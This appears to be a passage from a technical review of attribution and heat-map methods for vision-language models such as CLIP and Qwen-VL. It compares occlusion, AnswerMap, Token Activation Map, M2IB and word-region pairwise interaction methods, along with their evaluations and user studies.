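GLIMPSE can also explain a whole answer, whereas relevance propagation explains one output at a time. It computes a relevance table for each generated token and combines the tables into three maps. The first map scores regions of the image, giving more weight to answer tokens that the model was confident in and that are closely tied to the prompt. The second scores the words of the question, giving more weight to answer tokens that are closely tied to the image. The third scores the words of the answer by how strongly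 they are tied to both the image and the prompt. In one example, the model describes several dishes and wrongly mentions noodles. The map for "noodles" highlights an area with no noodles, but it has little effect on the combined image map because the model gave the word a low probability.

Shen reports the settings that scored best, and agreement with human maps measures how plausible a map looks to people. Shen also doesn't compare the results with a map that marks only the centre of the picture. Das and colleagues found that such a map agreed with the human maps better than their best network did. A correlation of 0.250 may therefore not be evidence that the map depends on the question.

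Shen also ran deletion and insertion tests, using the probability of the model's original response as the score. Over the first 30% of patches, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.617 for GLIMPSE, 0.719 for relevance propagation through the last 12 layers, and 0.723 for plain attention. The human maps scored 0.589 and did better than GLIMPSE at every reported stage of both tests. Marks made by people with no access to the model were therefore a slightly better guide to what it depended on than the best map computed from its internals.

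Different methods can also lead to opposite conclusions. Xing and colleagues optimised maps by masking the image, found a rank correlation of −0.20 with the same collection of human maps, and concluded that models use different regions from people. Shen argues that the correlation may be negative because the method rewards small, scattered regions. He used a different model and possibly different questions, so the two results don't settle the matter. They do show that a prompt has no single heat map independent of the method used to compute it.

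### One map per generated word

When a model writes a long answer, the heat map for a late word can highlight regions that belong to earlier words. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Qwen2-VL-2B, where the map for "fork" also highlights the plate the model had just mentioned.

Their method doesn't use attention. A decoder model chooses its next word by comparing the last layer's vector with a set of weights for each word in its vocabulary. Token Activation Map makes the same comparison at each image patch. If F holds the last-layer patch vectors and w the weights for a word, the unrefined map is A(word) = max(0, F·w). The method then averages the maps of all earlier words, including those in the prompt, with more weight for words closely related to the current one. It scales this average to fit the current map as well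 as possible and subtracts it:

refined map = A(word) − s × (weighted average of earlier maps).

Words identical to the current one are left out of the average, and a filter then removes isolated bright specks.

On a captioning dataset, Li and colleagues report gains of 5.45 to 11.0% over existing methods across seven models. Their score combines how well the maps for object words overlap with hand-drawn outlines and how empty the maps are for words like "the". They acknowledge that it measures plausibility, and argue that removal tests are invalid for these models because altering the image changes the text the model generates. Shen avoids this problem by keeping the original answer fixed and measuring its probability on the altered image.

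The formula has a more basic problem with questions because, in decoder models that read the image before the question, the patch vectors are the same whatever the question is. The unrefined map for "red" must then be identical for "What colour is the mug?" and "What colour is the napkin?" The question affects only the part that the method subtracts. Subtraction makes sense for a caption, where the map for "fork" should not highlight the plate. But in an answer about the mug, if "mug" is related to "red", subtraction may weaken the mug's region in the map. So computing a map with the prompt in place doesn't guarantee that the map reflects how the prompt changes the model's use of the image.

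### An information bottleneck for CLIP

Dual encoders need a different approach because the text never enters the image network. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) introduces M2IB, a method that adds noise to CLIP's internal values to find which ones must stay free of noise.

It pauses the image network at a chosen layer and gives each internal value h a dial λ between 0 and 1. The rest of the network then receives

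z = λh + σ(1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise and σ sets its strength. At λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. For each image-caption pair, M2IB adjusts the dials to maximise

similarity(image vector, caption vector) − β × (information let through).

The penalty β turns off every dial that contributes little to the match. The dials that stay on show which parts of the image CLIP needs to match it to that caption, and the map changes with the caption. M2IB then scores the words by repeating the process on the text with the image vector fixed. It fits the two maps separately, so it does not connect particular words to particular regions.

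Wang and colleagues tested the image maps by dimming each pixel according to its score and measuring the match with the caption again. On 2,000 web images with captions, the match improved in 41.6% of cases for M2IB, 37.4% for relevance propagation, and 35.7% for RISE. M2IB took 1.2 seconds per pair and RISE 7.8. On chest X-rays, where experts had drawn boxes around the findings, M2IB's maps overlapped with the boxes by 22.6%, barely more than the 21.7% for relevance propagation. (The underlying model was not trained to locate findings, so a faithful map could also score low.)

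The maps changed when the researchers replaced CLIP's trained weights with random ones, as they should if they describe the model. They also changed with β, σ and the choice of layer, so a fair comparison of two captions needs the same settings for both. A smaller β enlarges the highlighted area, so the area's size depends on β as well as on CLIP.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. The alternative is to change the image and record the output. The simplest way to do this, occlusion, replaces one cell of a grid at a time with grey and measures how much the output changes. An 8 by 8 grid takes 65 runs, one for the original image and one for each cell.

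Occlusion measures whether a cell is necessary, meaning whether the model needs it when everything else is visible. A region can also be sufficient, meaning that the model gives the same answer when it sees nothing else. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, define both for a set of regions S. If f is a probability and I_S is the image with everything except S replaced by the baseline input, then

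sufficiency(S) = f(I_S, T)

necessity(S) = 1 − f(I∖S, T).

An image region can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Suppose the café table has two red mugs and the question is "Is there a red mug?" Either mug alone is sufficient for "yes", but covering one leaves the other visible, so occlusion would give both mugs a value near zero. For the question "Is the mug to the left of the bowl?", the mug and the bowl are both necessary, but neither is sufficient alone.

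A heat map with one number per region can't show whether two regions can replace each other or only work together. Two interchangeable mugs may get the same pair of numbers as two objects that are both needed, depending on what the method measures. Which case applies depends on the prompt, because the same picture can contain interchangeable evidence for one question and regions that are all needed for another.

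### Searching for a small sufficient set

One way around this is to score sets of regions. A greedy search scores every region alone, keeps the highest-scoring one, then scores it together with each remaining region, and continues until it has ranked them all. With 64 regions this takes 2,080 model runs, or twice that if the score includes necessity as well as sufficiency. EAGLE (2026) applies greedy search to the answers of decoder models. Gu and colleagues count about 4,150 runs for greedy search on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

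Greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination. In the question about the mug and the bowl, neither object changes the score much alone, so the search may begin with something else. Gu and colleagues propose TRACE, which tests many random sets of regions, all of a size fixed in advance. It keeps the highest-scoring sets, raises the probability of drawing the regions that recur in them, and repeats. The final set can serve as the explanation or as a starting point for greedy search.

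The gain over greedy search is small on average. On POPE, the area under the insertion curve for Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 0.9305 to 0.9353 when greedy search started from a TRACE set. IGOS++, another mask-based method, scored 0.7754. The search methods have an advantage on this test because they choose regions by the same quantity it measures.

Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct mistakes on RePOPE, a relabelled version of POPE. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and applied a single TRACE mask to each image, which corrected 255 of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-1.5-7B. But they searched for masks that lead to the corrected answer, so the results show that some part of the image leads to that answer, not that the model had relied on that part before. If a model wrongly reports a mug, hiding most of the picture might produce a "no" only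 because little is left to see. The main comparison has no random masks of the same size, which would show how much of the effect comes from the choice of regions.

### AnswerMap: two answers for every cell

*AnswerMap* takes the idea of sufficiency and makes it cheap. Instead of covering one cell of a K by K grid, it cuts the picture into K horizontal bands and K vertical bands and shows the model each band alone. With every band comes the user's query and a yes/no question about whether it is present there. The method ignores the generated word and uses the model's logits for "yes" and "no" at the first position of the answer:

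p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)).

This gives one probability per row and one per column. The value of a cell is their product,

M_ij = p_row,i × p_column,j,

which is the outer product of the two lists. A cell scores high only if both its row and its column do.

Suppose K is 3 and the query is "a red mug". The rows score 0.05, 0.90 and 0.10 from top to bottom, and the columns score 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05 from left to right. The left cell of the middle row then scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the cell to its right scores 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The method needs 2K runs to fill K² cells, so this map takes six runs for nine cells, and an 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion.

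The product can highlight the wrong cells when two objects match. If one red mug is at the top right and another is at the middle left, both rows and both columns get a high "yes", so the map highlights all four cells where they cross, including the two empty ones. The row and column scores show which rows and columns contain a mug, but not which row goes with which column.

Thinner bands locate an object more precisely but may cut it into unrecognisable strips. In a test on 296 images, agreement with the model's own pointing was best at K = 6 and nearly disappeared at K = 40. A more stable version computes one map with 3 bands per side and another with 5, enlarges both to a common grid, and multiplies them. This also takes 16 runs. The boundaries of the two grids fall in different places, so the combined map has seven steps in each direction even though no band is narrower than a fifth of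 the image.

AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of the first answer token, which some commercial interfaces provide. The paper shows maps made from GPT-6-sol, a closed OpenAI model, through its interface. For "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", a single 8 by 8 grid highlighted two trucks in the same rows, and combining grids, which took 58 calls, narrowed the map to the correct truck. The GPT-6-sol maps are only examples, since the paper reports test scores only for open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters.

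### Agreement with pointing, and deletion

*AnswerMap* compares the method with others in two tests, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. The agreement test measures whether the map is high at the coordinates the model gives when asked to point to an object. The area under the curve is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing this point above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. The deletion test takes questions the model answered correctly, replaces the 8 of 64 cells with the highest map values with grey, and counts how often the answer changes.

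The agreement figures below come from 800 descriptions of objects in photographs (RefCOCOg). The deletion figures come from 400 questions from TextVQA and 800 questions about objects and their relations from GQA.

| Map | Agreement, area under curve | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 3 and 5 bands combined | 0.85 | 52% | – |
| AnswerMap, 8 bands | 0.82 | 53% | 22% |
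| Occlusion | 0.65 | 49% | 18% |
| Relevance propagation | 0.66 | 37% | 17% |
| Token Activation Map | 0.69 | 33% | 9% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 19% | 3% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8% | 5% |

Token Activation Map explains a word that the model generates, so its test conditions were slightly different. Attention maps scored below chance in the agreement test, even though the researchers chose the best layer for them using some of the test examples. They attribute this to attention falling on patches unrelated to the text, which means the map changes little when the query changes.

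Two controls kept the model's point fixed and changed the image given to AnswerMap. A blank image produced a flat map and an area of exactly 0.50. A photograph from another example produced a map that followed that photograph and scored 0.475. AnswerMap therefore can't locate the object from the query alone.

AnswerMap has a large lead in agreement, but the test favours it. The model points when asked to locate the object, and it produces the map by answering whether the object is in each band, so both tasks require it to locate the object. Good agreement shows that the two locations are consistent, but not that the map explains the model's answers to other questions.

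Deletion is the better test of an explanation, and AnswerMap beats occlusion only modestly on it. Its lead on TextVQA is fewer than 20 questions, and on the three other models tested (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3.5-8B) its lead is less than one percentage point. AnswerMap's main advantage is therefore that it reaches about the same result as occlusion with a quarter of the runs.

A map of sufficient regions probably does so well in a test of necessity because the answer to a TextVQA question is usually written in one place. If the word that answers the question appears only on one sign, that sign is both sufficient and necessary. GQA questions often depend on several objects or on evidence that appears more than once, and every method changes fewer answers there. Deleting AnswerMap's region still changes about five times as many GQA answers as deleting a random one.

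### A different question from the one the map explains

The main weakness of AnswerMap is that it doesn't measure the answer it is supposed to explain. If a model answers "red" to "What colour is the mug?", AnswerMap doesn't use the probability of "red". It puts the whole question into a template that asks whether "the following" is present in a strip of the image. A question can't be present in a photograph, and the model apparently treats the template as asking about relevance. The deletion results suggest that this works reasonably well, but the map shows which parts of the image the model identifies as relevant when asked, and the model may have used other parts to answer the question.

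AnswerMap can highlight a region even when the answer didn't depend on the image. Removing the whole image identified the TextVQA questions that Qwen3-VL-4B could answer without it. Deleting the region AnswerMap highlighted changed 57% of the answers that needed the image and 22% of those that didn't. The map's highest value, which measures how strongly the model singles out a location, did not distinguish the two groups (area under the curve of 0.49). For example, a model could answer "yellow" to a question about a banana from its language prior, and AnswerMap would still highlight the banana.

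The paper says that reliance on the image is "guaranteed by construction". This is true in a limited sense for answers computed from the map, such as a location taken from its brightest area. Identical strips would give a flat map, as happened with the blank image. The guarantee doesn't cover answers the model wrote in the usual way. The language prior can also have some influence on the map, because a strip showing a café table may make a mug seem more likely than a strip showing the ceiling.

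The map can still be useful. In 4,006 cases the model said an object was present, and it was wrong in 223 of them. The highest value in the map separated the correct answers from the wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.83. Giving the model an enlarged crop of the region the map highlighted raised its accuracy on 500 TextVQA questions from 91.6% to 92.4%, while a random crop lowered it to 89.0%. The paper's summary says the crop fixes half of the model's wrong answers, but there were only 42 of these, and a random crop fixed 38%.

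AnswerMap's map will nearly always change with the prompt, because the method includes the prompt in its question about every band. For "What colour is the mug?" and "What colour is the napkin?", it should highlight the mug and then the napkin, even if the model answered "red" both times without using either. Token Activation Map has the opposite problem, since its unrefined map for "red" can't change with the prompt in many decoder models. Occlusion and relevance propagation are better suited to this comparison because they can measure the same answer, "red", under both questions. None of these studies reports that experiment.

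Showing the model one band at a time also loses relations between regions. For "Is the mug to the left of the bowl?", the mug and the bowl fall in different vertical bands, so the model could reasonably answer no for each band, although it needs both objects to answer the question. A horizontal band may contain both, but then the map shows only their vertical position. Wider bands help when the objects are close together. Occlusion keeps the rest of the image visible and can identify both objects as important for that prompt, as long as neither has a substitute, but it doesn't show which word made each one matter.

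## The second view: explanations must pair words with regions

On the second view, an explanation should mainly show which words the model connected with which image regions, so it needs a number for each pair of a word and a region. A heat map and a set of highlighted words, even if both are accurate, don't show whether the model connected the word "mug" with the mug in the image.

Agarwal makes the general case for this view in a position paper from June 2025. A model might add evidence from the image to evidence from the text, or it might use each to interpret the other, and separate image and word maps can look the same either way. Agarwal calls explaining each input separately "explainability of parts" and wants researchers to stop relying on it for models that take several kinds of input. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* had already argued in 2024 that models which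 compare two texts need pairwise explanations because of how they compute their score. The score is a product of two vectors, as in CLIP, so neither text contributes anything without the other.

### A pneumonia diagnosis

Agarwal illustrates the problem with a model that reads a chest X-ray and a patient's notes and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. A clinician finds no sign of pneumonia on the X-ray. Separate explanations for the image and the text highlight parts of the lungs and phrases such as "common cold" and "fatigue", so a reader would assume that the model used both sources. But the model ignored the X-ray and relied on "common cold". Agarwal names no model or dataset, so the case is an illustration, not an experiment.

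The X-ray case is also weaker support for pairing than it seems. If the model ignores the X-ray, covering any part of it changes nothing, so an accurate removal map is blank. The map that highlights the lungs is therefore wrong, and a correct heat map would have exposed the shortcut without any pairs. Agarwal also cites an experiment by Neo and colleagues, which has the same limitation. Removing an object's image tokens hurt a model's ability to identify the object more than removing the tokens that a gradient method had ranked highest. This is evidence against the gradient method, but a better heat map could have found the object's tokens without pairs. The argument for pairs is much stronger when the model uses both inputs and both maps are correct.

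### Models with identical maps

Suppose an image has two patches, a (the mug) and b (the lemons), and a caption has two words, c ("mug") and d ("lemons"). Each variable is 1 if that input is present and 0 if it is not. Two models score the match as follows:

Model X: f = a·c + b·d

Model Y: f = a·d + b·c

Model X matches the mug to "mug" and the lemons to "lemons". Model Y matches the mug to "lemons" and the lemons to "mug". With everything present, both score 2. Removing the mug patch leaves b·d = 1 in X and b·c = 1 in Y, so the score falls by 1 in both models. Removing the other patch or either word also lowers both scores by 1. The two models therefore have the same image map and the same word map, although their pairings are opposite.

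An additive model can produce these maps too. Model Z, with f = a + b + c + d − 2, also scores 2 and loses 1 when any single input is removed, but no input changes the effect of another. The maps therefore can't show which word the model paired with which region, or whether it paired words with regions at all.

Scoring single inputs more carefully would not distinguish X from Y. Model Y is model X with the two words swapped, and the two words play equivalent roles in X. Any method that treats inputs alike must therefore give the two words the same score, and the two patches the same score, even if it averages over many masks.

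A table of pairs does distinguish X from Y. The table for X has a 1 for the mug patch and "mug", a 1 for the lemon patch and "lemons", and zeros elsewhere. For Y, the ones and zeros are swapped. In both tables every row and every column adds up to 1, and these totals are the two maps. Adding up the pairs gives a heat map, but the heat map doesn't contain enough information to recover the pairs.

Models sometimes pair words with unexpected regions. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* gives an example where CLIP's strongest link is between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch of the image that reads "dollar". The paper also reports a test that combined four photographs into one image, with a text naming the four objects, and measured how much of an explanation's weight fell in the right place. A random explanation would score 0.25. Relevance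 propagation scored 0.28, and pairwise methods scored between 0.81 and 0.92. Single-input methods such as relevance propagation could hardly have done well, because they had one set of scores for the whole text. It would have been fairer to compare the pairwise methods with a separate map for each word.

### The reply: one map per shortened prompt

A supporter of heat maps can recover the pairing by computing more of them. Write D_r(T) for the importance of region r under the prompt T, and T∖t for the prompt without the word t. The change in the region's importance when the word disappears is

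D_r(T) − D_r(T∖t) = [f(I,T) − f(I∖r,T)] − [f(I,T∖t) − f(I∖r,T∖t)]

= f(I,T) − f(I∖r,T) − f(I,T∖t) + f(I∖r,T∖t).

This is the four-term difference again, with one region and one word in place of the whole image and the whole text. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) uses the same four terms to measure how two inputs interact while the rest of the input stays fixed. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) defines the interaction of two inputs as how much the effect of removing one changes when the other is also removed. The order doesn't matter, so covering the region and measuring the change in the word map gives the same number as removing the word and measuring the change in the region map.

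The identity also holds for maps that average over many masks. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that the interaction between two features is the SHAP value of the first when the second is present, minus the SHAP value of the first when the second is absent.

Three image maps are enough to tell the toy models apart. Each cell below lists the importance of the mug patch first and the lemon patch second.

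| Model | Full caption | Without "mug" | Without "lemons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: a·c + b·d | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Y: a·d + b·c | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Z: a + b + c + d − 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

When the word "mug" is removed from the question, the mug patch loses its importance in X, the lemon patch loses its importance in Y, and nothing changes in Z. For a ten-word question, this approach needs 11 maps, one for the full question and one for each removed word. Computing these maps by occlusion on an 8 by 8 grid takes 715 model runs.

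The reply works, but only by dropping the claim that the map for the actual prompt is enough. The differences between the 11 maps are a pairwise explanation in a different layout. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, which supports pairwise explanations, offers much the same display by letting the reader select a word and see its pairs as a heat map. It is still disputed whether removing one word at a time measures the pairs well.

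### Problems with removing one word

The identity applies only to maps whose values are differences in the model's output. Attention weights are not output differences, so subtracting one attention map from another doesn't give an interaction. The identity also fails if the maps are rescaled separately. Suppose two regions have importance 0.6 and 0.3 under the full prompt, and 0.2 and 0.1 without the word "mug". The interactions are 0.4 and 0.2. If each map is scaled so that its highest value is 1, as programs often do for display, both maps become 1 and 0.5, and subtracting them gives zero for both regions.

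Removing a word can also leave a broken sentence. "What colour is the mug?" becomes "What colour is the?", and the model's output may change because of the bad grammar as well as the missing word. Putting a neutral filler in the gap keeps the other words in position but doesn't repair the sentence. Pairwise methods that remove words have the same problem, and it gets worse as they remove more words, so deleting one word at a time is safer in this respect. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* warns that heavily masked captions become ambiguous and unlike anything the model normally receives.

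Removing "mug" from the question may also change the model's answer, for example to "brown", the colour of the table. The identity holds only if the target is "red" in both maps. Even with the same target, the result includes the effect of asking about a different object, or about none.

Even with a sensible sentence and a fixed target, the result describes the pair in only one context, the term *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses for the rest of the input. Suppose the caption is "a red mug" and a model scores 1 if the mug patch, "red" and "mug" are all present, and 0 otherwise. Removing "red" lowers the patch's importance from 1 to 0, so the interaction between "red" and the patch is 1. The interaction between "mug" and the patch is also 1. The two interactions add up to 2, although removing the patch lowers the score by only 1.

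Redundant words cause the opposite error. Suppose the caption is "a mug, a cup" and the model gives a score of 1 if the mug patch is present with either word, and 0 otherwise. Removing either word alone leaves the patch's importance at 1, because the other word is still there. Both interactions are therefore 0, although the patch matters only because of these words. Removing both words together would reveal this, but a ten-word prompt has 45 pairs to remove and 1,024 possible subsets to keep.

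Shapley and Banzhaf indices deal with this by averaging each interaction over many contexts. In both examples, the interaction between a word and the patch is 1 in one context and 0 in the other, so the average is 0.5 for each word. The two averages add up to 1, as they should. But they are the same in both examples, so they can't show whether the words worked together or could replace each other.

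In this case, the interaction between the two words distinguishes the two possibilities. Averaged over the patch being present and absent, it is +0.5 when the model needs both words and −0.5 when either word is enough. Word-region pairs alone therefore don't always explain the model's behavior, which is a reason to use methods that also score pairs of words and pairs of regions. Pairwise scores can also miss differences between models, as heat maps do, because some models differ only in how they combine three or more inputs.

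### Agarwal's three requirements

Agarwal proposes three requirements for explanations of models with several kinds of input, or modalities. Let x be the complete input, x₋m the same input with modality m replaced by something neutral, and E_m the explanation for that modality, such as the heat map for the image. The requirement called Granger modality influence is that there are constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0 such that, for every input,

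‖E_m(x) − E_m(x₋m)‖ ≥ α·|f(x) − f(x₋m)| − β.

If removing the image changes the output a lot, the image's explanation must change a lot too. This requirement can catch an explanation that hides a dependence. For example, with two interchangeable red mugs, an occlusion map is nearly blank, but removing the whole photograph might still overturn the answer. If it does, the map fails the requirement when β is small.

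Agarwal says the condition also stops an explanation from overstating a modality, but it sets only a lower limit on how much the explanation changes. In the pneumonia case, removing the X-ray doesn't change the output, so the right side is −β and any explanation meets the condition, including the misleading map over the lungs. Ruling out that map would require an upper limit on how much the explanation may change when the output hardly does. Some choices of constants also let every explanation meet the condition. If f is a probability, it can't change by more than 1, so setting α and β both to 1 means the right side is never positive.

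The formula also differs from its description in the paper's abstract. The abstract describes measuring how removing one modality changes the explanation for another, which would at least concern the link between image and text. The formula instead compares a modality's explanation before and after that same modality is removed.

The requirement called synergistic faithfulness has two parts, both based on what the explanation highlights in modality m. (A later metric has the same name but is a different test.)

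Keep: |f(x) − f(x with only the highlighted parts of m)| ≤ ε_keep

Remove: |f(x) − f(x without the highlighted parts of m)| ≥ ε_remove

The remove test does catch the pneumonia error. Removing the highlighted parts of the lungs leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so the map fails the test at any threshold above zero. The test is in effect a deletion test with the text left complete, which supporters of heat maps already use.

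Despite the name, neither part tests synergy, because each alters only one modality at a time. If an explanation highlights the mug patch, keeping only that patch and the full caption gives a score of 1 in both model X and model Y. Removing the patch instead also gives 1 in both. The scores differ only when the test reduces both the image and the caption. With just the mug patch and the word "mug", X scores 1 and Y scores 0.

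The last requirement, unified stability, limits how much explanations may change:

Same modality: ‖E_m(x_m) − E_m(x′_m)‖ ≤ L′·‖x_m − x′_m‖, where x_m and x′_m mean the same

Across modalities: ‖E_n(x_m + η) − E_n(x_m)‖ ≤ L·‖η‖, for a tiny change η

Agarwal illustrates the first of these with a slightly altered photograph of a dog. The model's caption stayed the same, but the explanation's ranking of concepts changed, putting "memes" above "puppy".

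These limits are of little use for judging the effect of a prompt, although stability is a reasonable thing to want. Replacing "mug" with "napkin" is not a tiny change, so they don't specify how far the heat map should move. A map that always marks the centre of the picture meets the limit across modalities perfectly, because it never changes with the question. Neither limit covers what a paraphrase does to the image map, since the limit within a modality covers its effect on the word scores and the limit across modalities covers only tiny changes.

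For maps made by removing regions, the identity above provides the missing standard. When a word is removed, each region's importance should change by exactly the interaction between that region and that word. Under this standard, a region's importance would stay the same only if the interaction is zero.

### What people did with the displays

Word-region pairs may contain more information without helping people. In 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether pairs help people, using MultiViz, a toolkit that combines several displays. The models they tested were older than today's decoder models. The participants were unpaid volunteers who had, or were studying for, a STEM degree and knew at least the basics of machine learning.

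In the main study, participants tried to predict a model's output from the displays. For each task, one group of three people saw separate importance scores for each modality, and another group of three also saw a display of interactions. Each person made 20 predictions. For agreement between participants, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Interaction display | Correct without it | Correct with it | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
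|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | One map each for image and question | 55.0% | 65.0% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Film genre from poster and plot | Regions paired with selected words | 50.0% | 53.7% | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Sentiment in videos | Video and sound paired with selected words | 71.7% | 76.7% | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The largest gain was ten points, or six of 60 predictions, on questions about photographs. For these, the researchers used DIME, which separates the interaction between image and text from the effects of each alone, but then shows that interaction as an image map and a word map rather than as word-region pairs. These maps could distinguish model X from the additive model Z, but not from model Y.

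In the film task, people made about two more correct predictions out of 60 with pairs of words and regions than without them. The scores of the three people who worked without pairs differed by much more than that. Agreement between people rose more clearly, but people can agree on a wrong prediction.

The full toolkit raised accuracy on photographs to 81.7%. It also showed what individual units near the end of the network respond to, with other examples that activate them strongly. In 80% of cases, participants who had the full toolkit found the pages about these units more useful than the overview, which contained the interaction maps.

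Word-region pairs seem to have helped more in a study of model errors. For each of two question-answering models, ten people sorted wrong answers by cause: the model had misperceived an input, had failed to connect the question with the image, or had connected them but still reasoned badly. Five of the ten used MultiViz, which uses second derivatives to find the image regions that interact with any word the user chooses. In one example, MultiViz linked "pizza" most strongly to the box around the pizza, so all five concluded that the model had failed in its final reasoning. In another, it found no link between the words of the question and a man's jeans, and they agreed that the model had failed to connect the question with the image.

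For the model that answers questions about photographs, agreement among participants classifying its mistakes was 0.60 with MultiViz and 0.14 without it. Participants named the word-by-word displays as the most helpful of those that showed interactions. The comparison group saw only the input and the two answers, so the results don't separate the benefit of pairing words with regions from the benefit of ordinary importance maps. Liang and colleagues also had no correct classification of the mistakes to check against, so they used agreement and the participants' own confidence.

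The toolkit's most concrete success came from inspecting units rather than word-region pairs. Three people inspected units associated with wrong answers and found that two of the units responded to questions about colour. This led the researchers to a bug in widely used code that swapped the image's red and blue channels. The model had often connected the right words with the right objects but then named the wrong colour.

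*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* cites these studies as showing that pairwise displays are necessary for understanding complex models, which goes well beyond their results. The paper leaves the usability of its own displays to future research. A useful experiment would give one group a pairwise display and another a heat map for each shortened prompt, and ask both groups to tell a model like X from a model like Y.

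A larger study gives a reason to distrust the confidence ratings. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) showed 160 people answers from systems that had received either colour or greyscale versions of photographs and computer-made scenes. Participants always saw the colour version and didn't know that the system might have received a greyscale one. Half of them also read the system's explanation in words, which sometimes mentioned colours missing from its input. The researchers expected these explanations to reveal that the system lacked colour information, but the explanations mostly made the systems seem more competent, whether or not the answers were right. The study didn't test heat maps or pairs, but the same effect could partly explain why confidence rose with MultiViz, from 2.15 to 4.21 on a five-point scale for questions about photographs.

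## Pairing words with regions in CLIP by differentiation

A table of word-region pairs is only worth displaying if its numbers describe the model. For CLIP, calculus offers a way to compute them without removing any words or patches. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derived the method for models that compare two sentences. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended it to captions and images. (Lucas Möller, also spelled Moeller, is the first author of both papers.)

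### From the four-term difference to a table of pairs

The method builds on integrated gradients, a standard way to explain a model with one input. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, but the change from a black image to a photograph is large, and the gradient may vary along the way. For example, if F(x) = x² and x moves from 0 to 3, F rises by 9. The gradient at the end point is 6, and multiplying it by the distance, 3, gives 18, twice the real change. The average gradient between 0 and 3 is 3, and 3 × 3 gives the correct 9. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline input to the real one.

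For two inputs, the starting point is the four-term difference, with a black image as I0 and a caption of padding tokens as T0:

f(I,T) − f(I0,T) − f(I,T0) + f(I0,T0).

This is the effect of adding the caption when the photograph is present, f(I,T) − f(I,T0), minus the effect of adding it when the image is black, f(I0,T) − f(I0,T0). Each effect is the sum of many tiny steps from T0 to T, which is an integral over the text. The gap between the two effects is in turn the sum of many tiny steps from I0 to I. The four-term difference therefore equals a double integral,

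Σ_ij ∫∫ ∂²f(x,y)/∂x_i∂y_j dx_i dy_j,

where x runs from I0 to I and y from T0 to T. The mixed second derivative measures how much a small change in the image value x_i alters the effect of a small change in the text value y_j. In an additive model it is zero everywhere.

So far this works for any differentiable model with two inputs. CLIP's score has a simpler form, u(x)·v(y), which is the sum of u_k(x)·v_k(y) over the coordinates k of the two vectors. Differentiating once by x_i and once by y_j gives

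∂²f/∂x_i∂y_j = Σ_k (∂u_k/∂x_i) × (∂v_k/∂y_j).

The first factor doesn't involve the text and the second doesn't involve the image, so the double integral splits into a product of two single ones:

J^image_ki = average of ∂u_k/∂x_i along the line from I0 to I

J^text_kj = average of ∂v_k/∂y_j along the line from T0 to T.

A table of the derivatives of several outputs with respect to several inputs is a Jacobian, so Möller and colleagues named these averages integrated Jacobians. A program approximates each one by averaging over evenly spaced points on the line, 50 of them in the CLIP study. The attribution to image value i and text value j is then

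A_ij = (I − I0)_i × (Σ_k J^image_ki × J^text_kj) × (T − T0)_j.

Each patch and each word has hundreds of values. Adding up every A_ij that belongs to patch r and word t gives one number for the pair, A(r,t).

There is a simpler way to read this number. The image Jacobian divides the difference between the photograph's vector and the black image's vector into one share per patch, p_r. The text Jacobian does the same for the caption and gives one share per word, q_t. The number for a pair is the dot product of the two shares:

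A(r,t) = p_r · q_t.

In the simplified model with one coordinate for lemons and one for mugs, the lemon patch contributes (3, 0) to the image vector and the mug patch contributes (0, 2). Suppose the caption is "mug, lemons", where "mug" contributes (0, 1) to the text vector and "lemons" contributes (1, 0). The mug patch scores 2 with "mug" and 0 with "lemons", while the lemon patch scores 3 with "lemons" and 0 with "mug". These four scores add up to 5, the score of the whole photograph, (3, 2), with the whole caption, (1, 1).

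The patch shares p_r are the same for every caption, and a new caption changes only the vectors that multiply them.

A reader can select a word to see its heat map, or draw a box in the image to see which words the boxed region supports or opposes.

### Why the encoders must be separate

The split fails if the encoders exchange information. In a decoder model, the kind that answers questions, words and patches pass through the same layers, so the derivative with respect to a patch depends on the words and the two factors no longer separate. The double integral is still valid, but computing it would require second derivatives at every combination of an image step and a text step. With 50 steps for each input, that is 2,500 points, while CLIP needs only first derivatives at 100 points. The method therefore suits dual encoders but would take much more computation in decoder models.

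### Two approximations

The pairs add up to the four-term difference, apart from the error from using a limited number of steps. To present them as a breakdown of CLIP's score, Moeller and colleagues also assume that the score is near zero whenever the image is black or the caption is empty. This assumption may fail because CLIP scales its vectors to length one, so even a black image has a vector that can partly match a caption.

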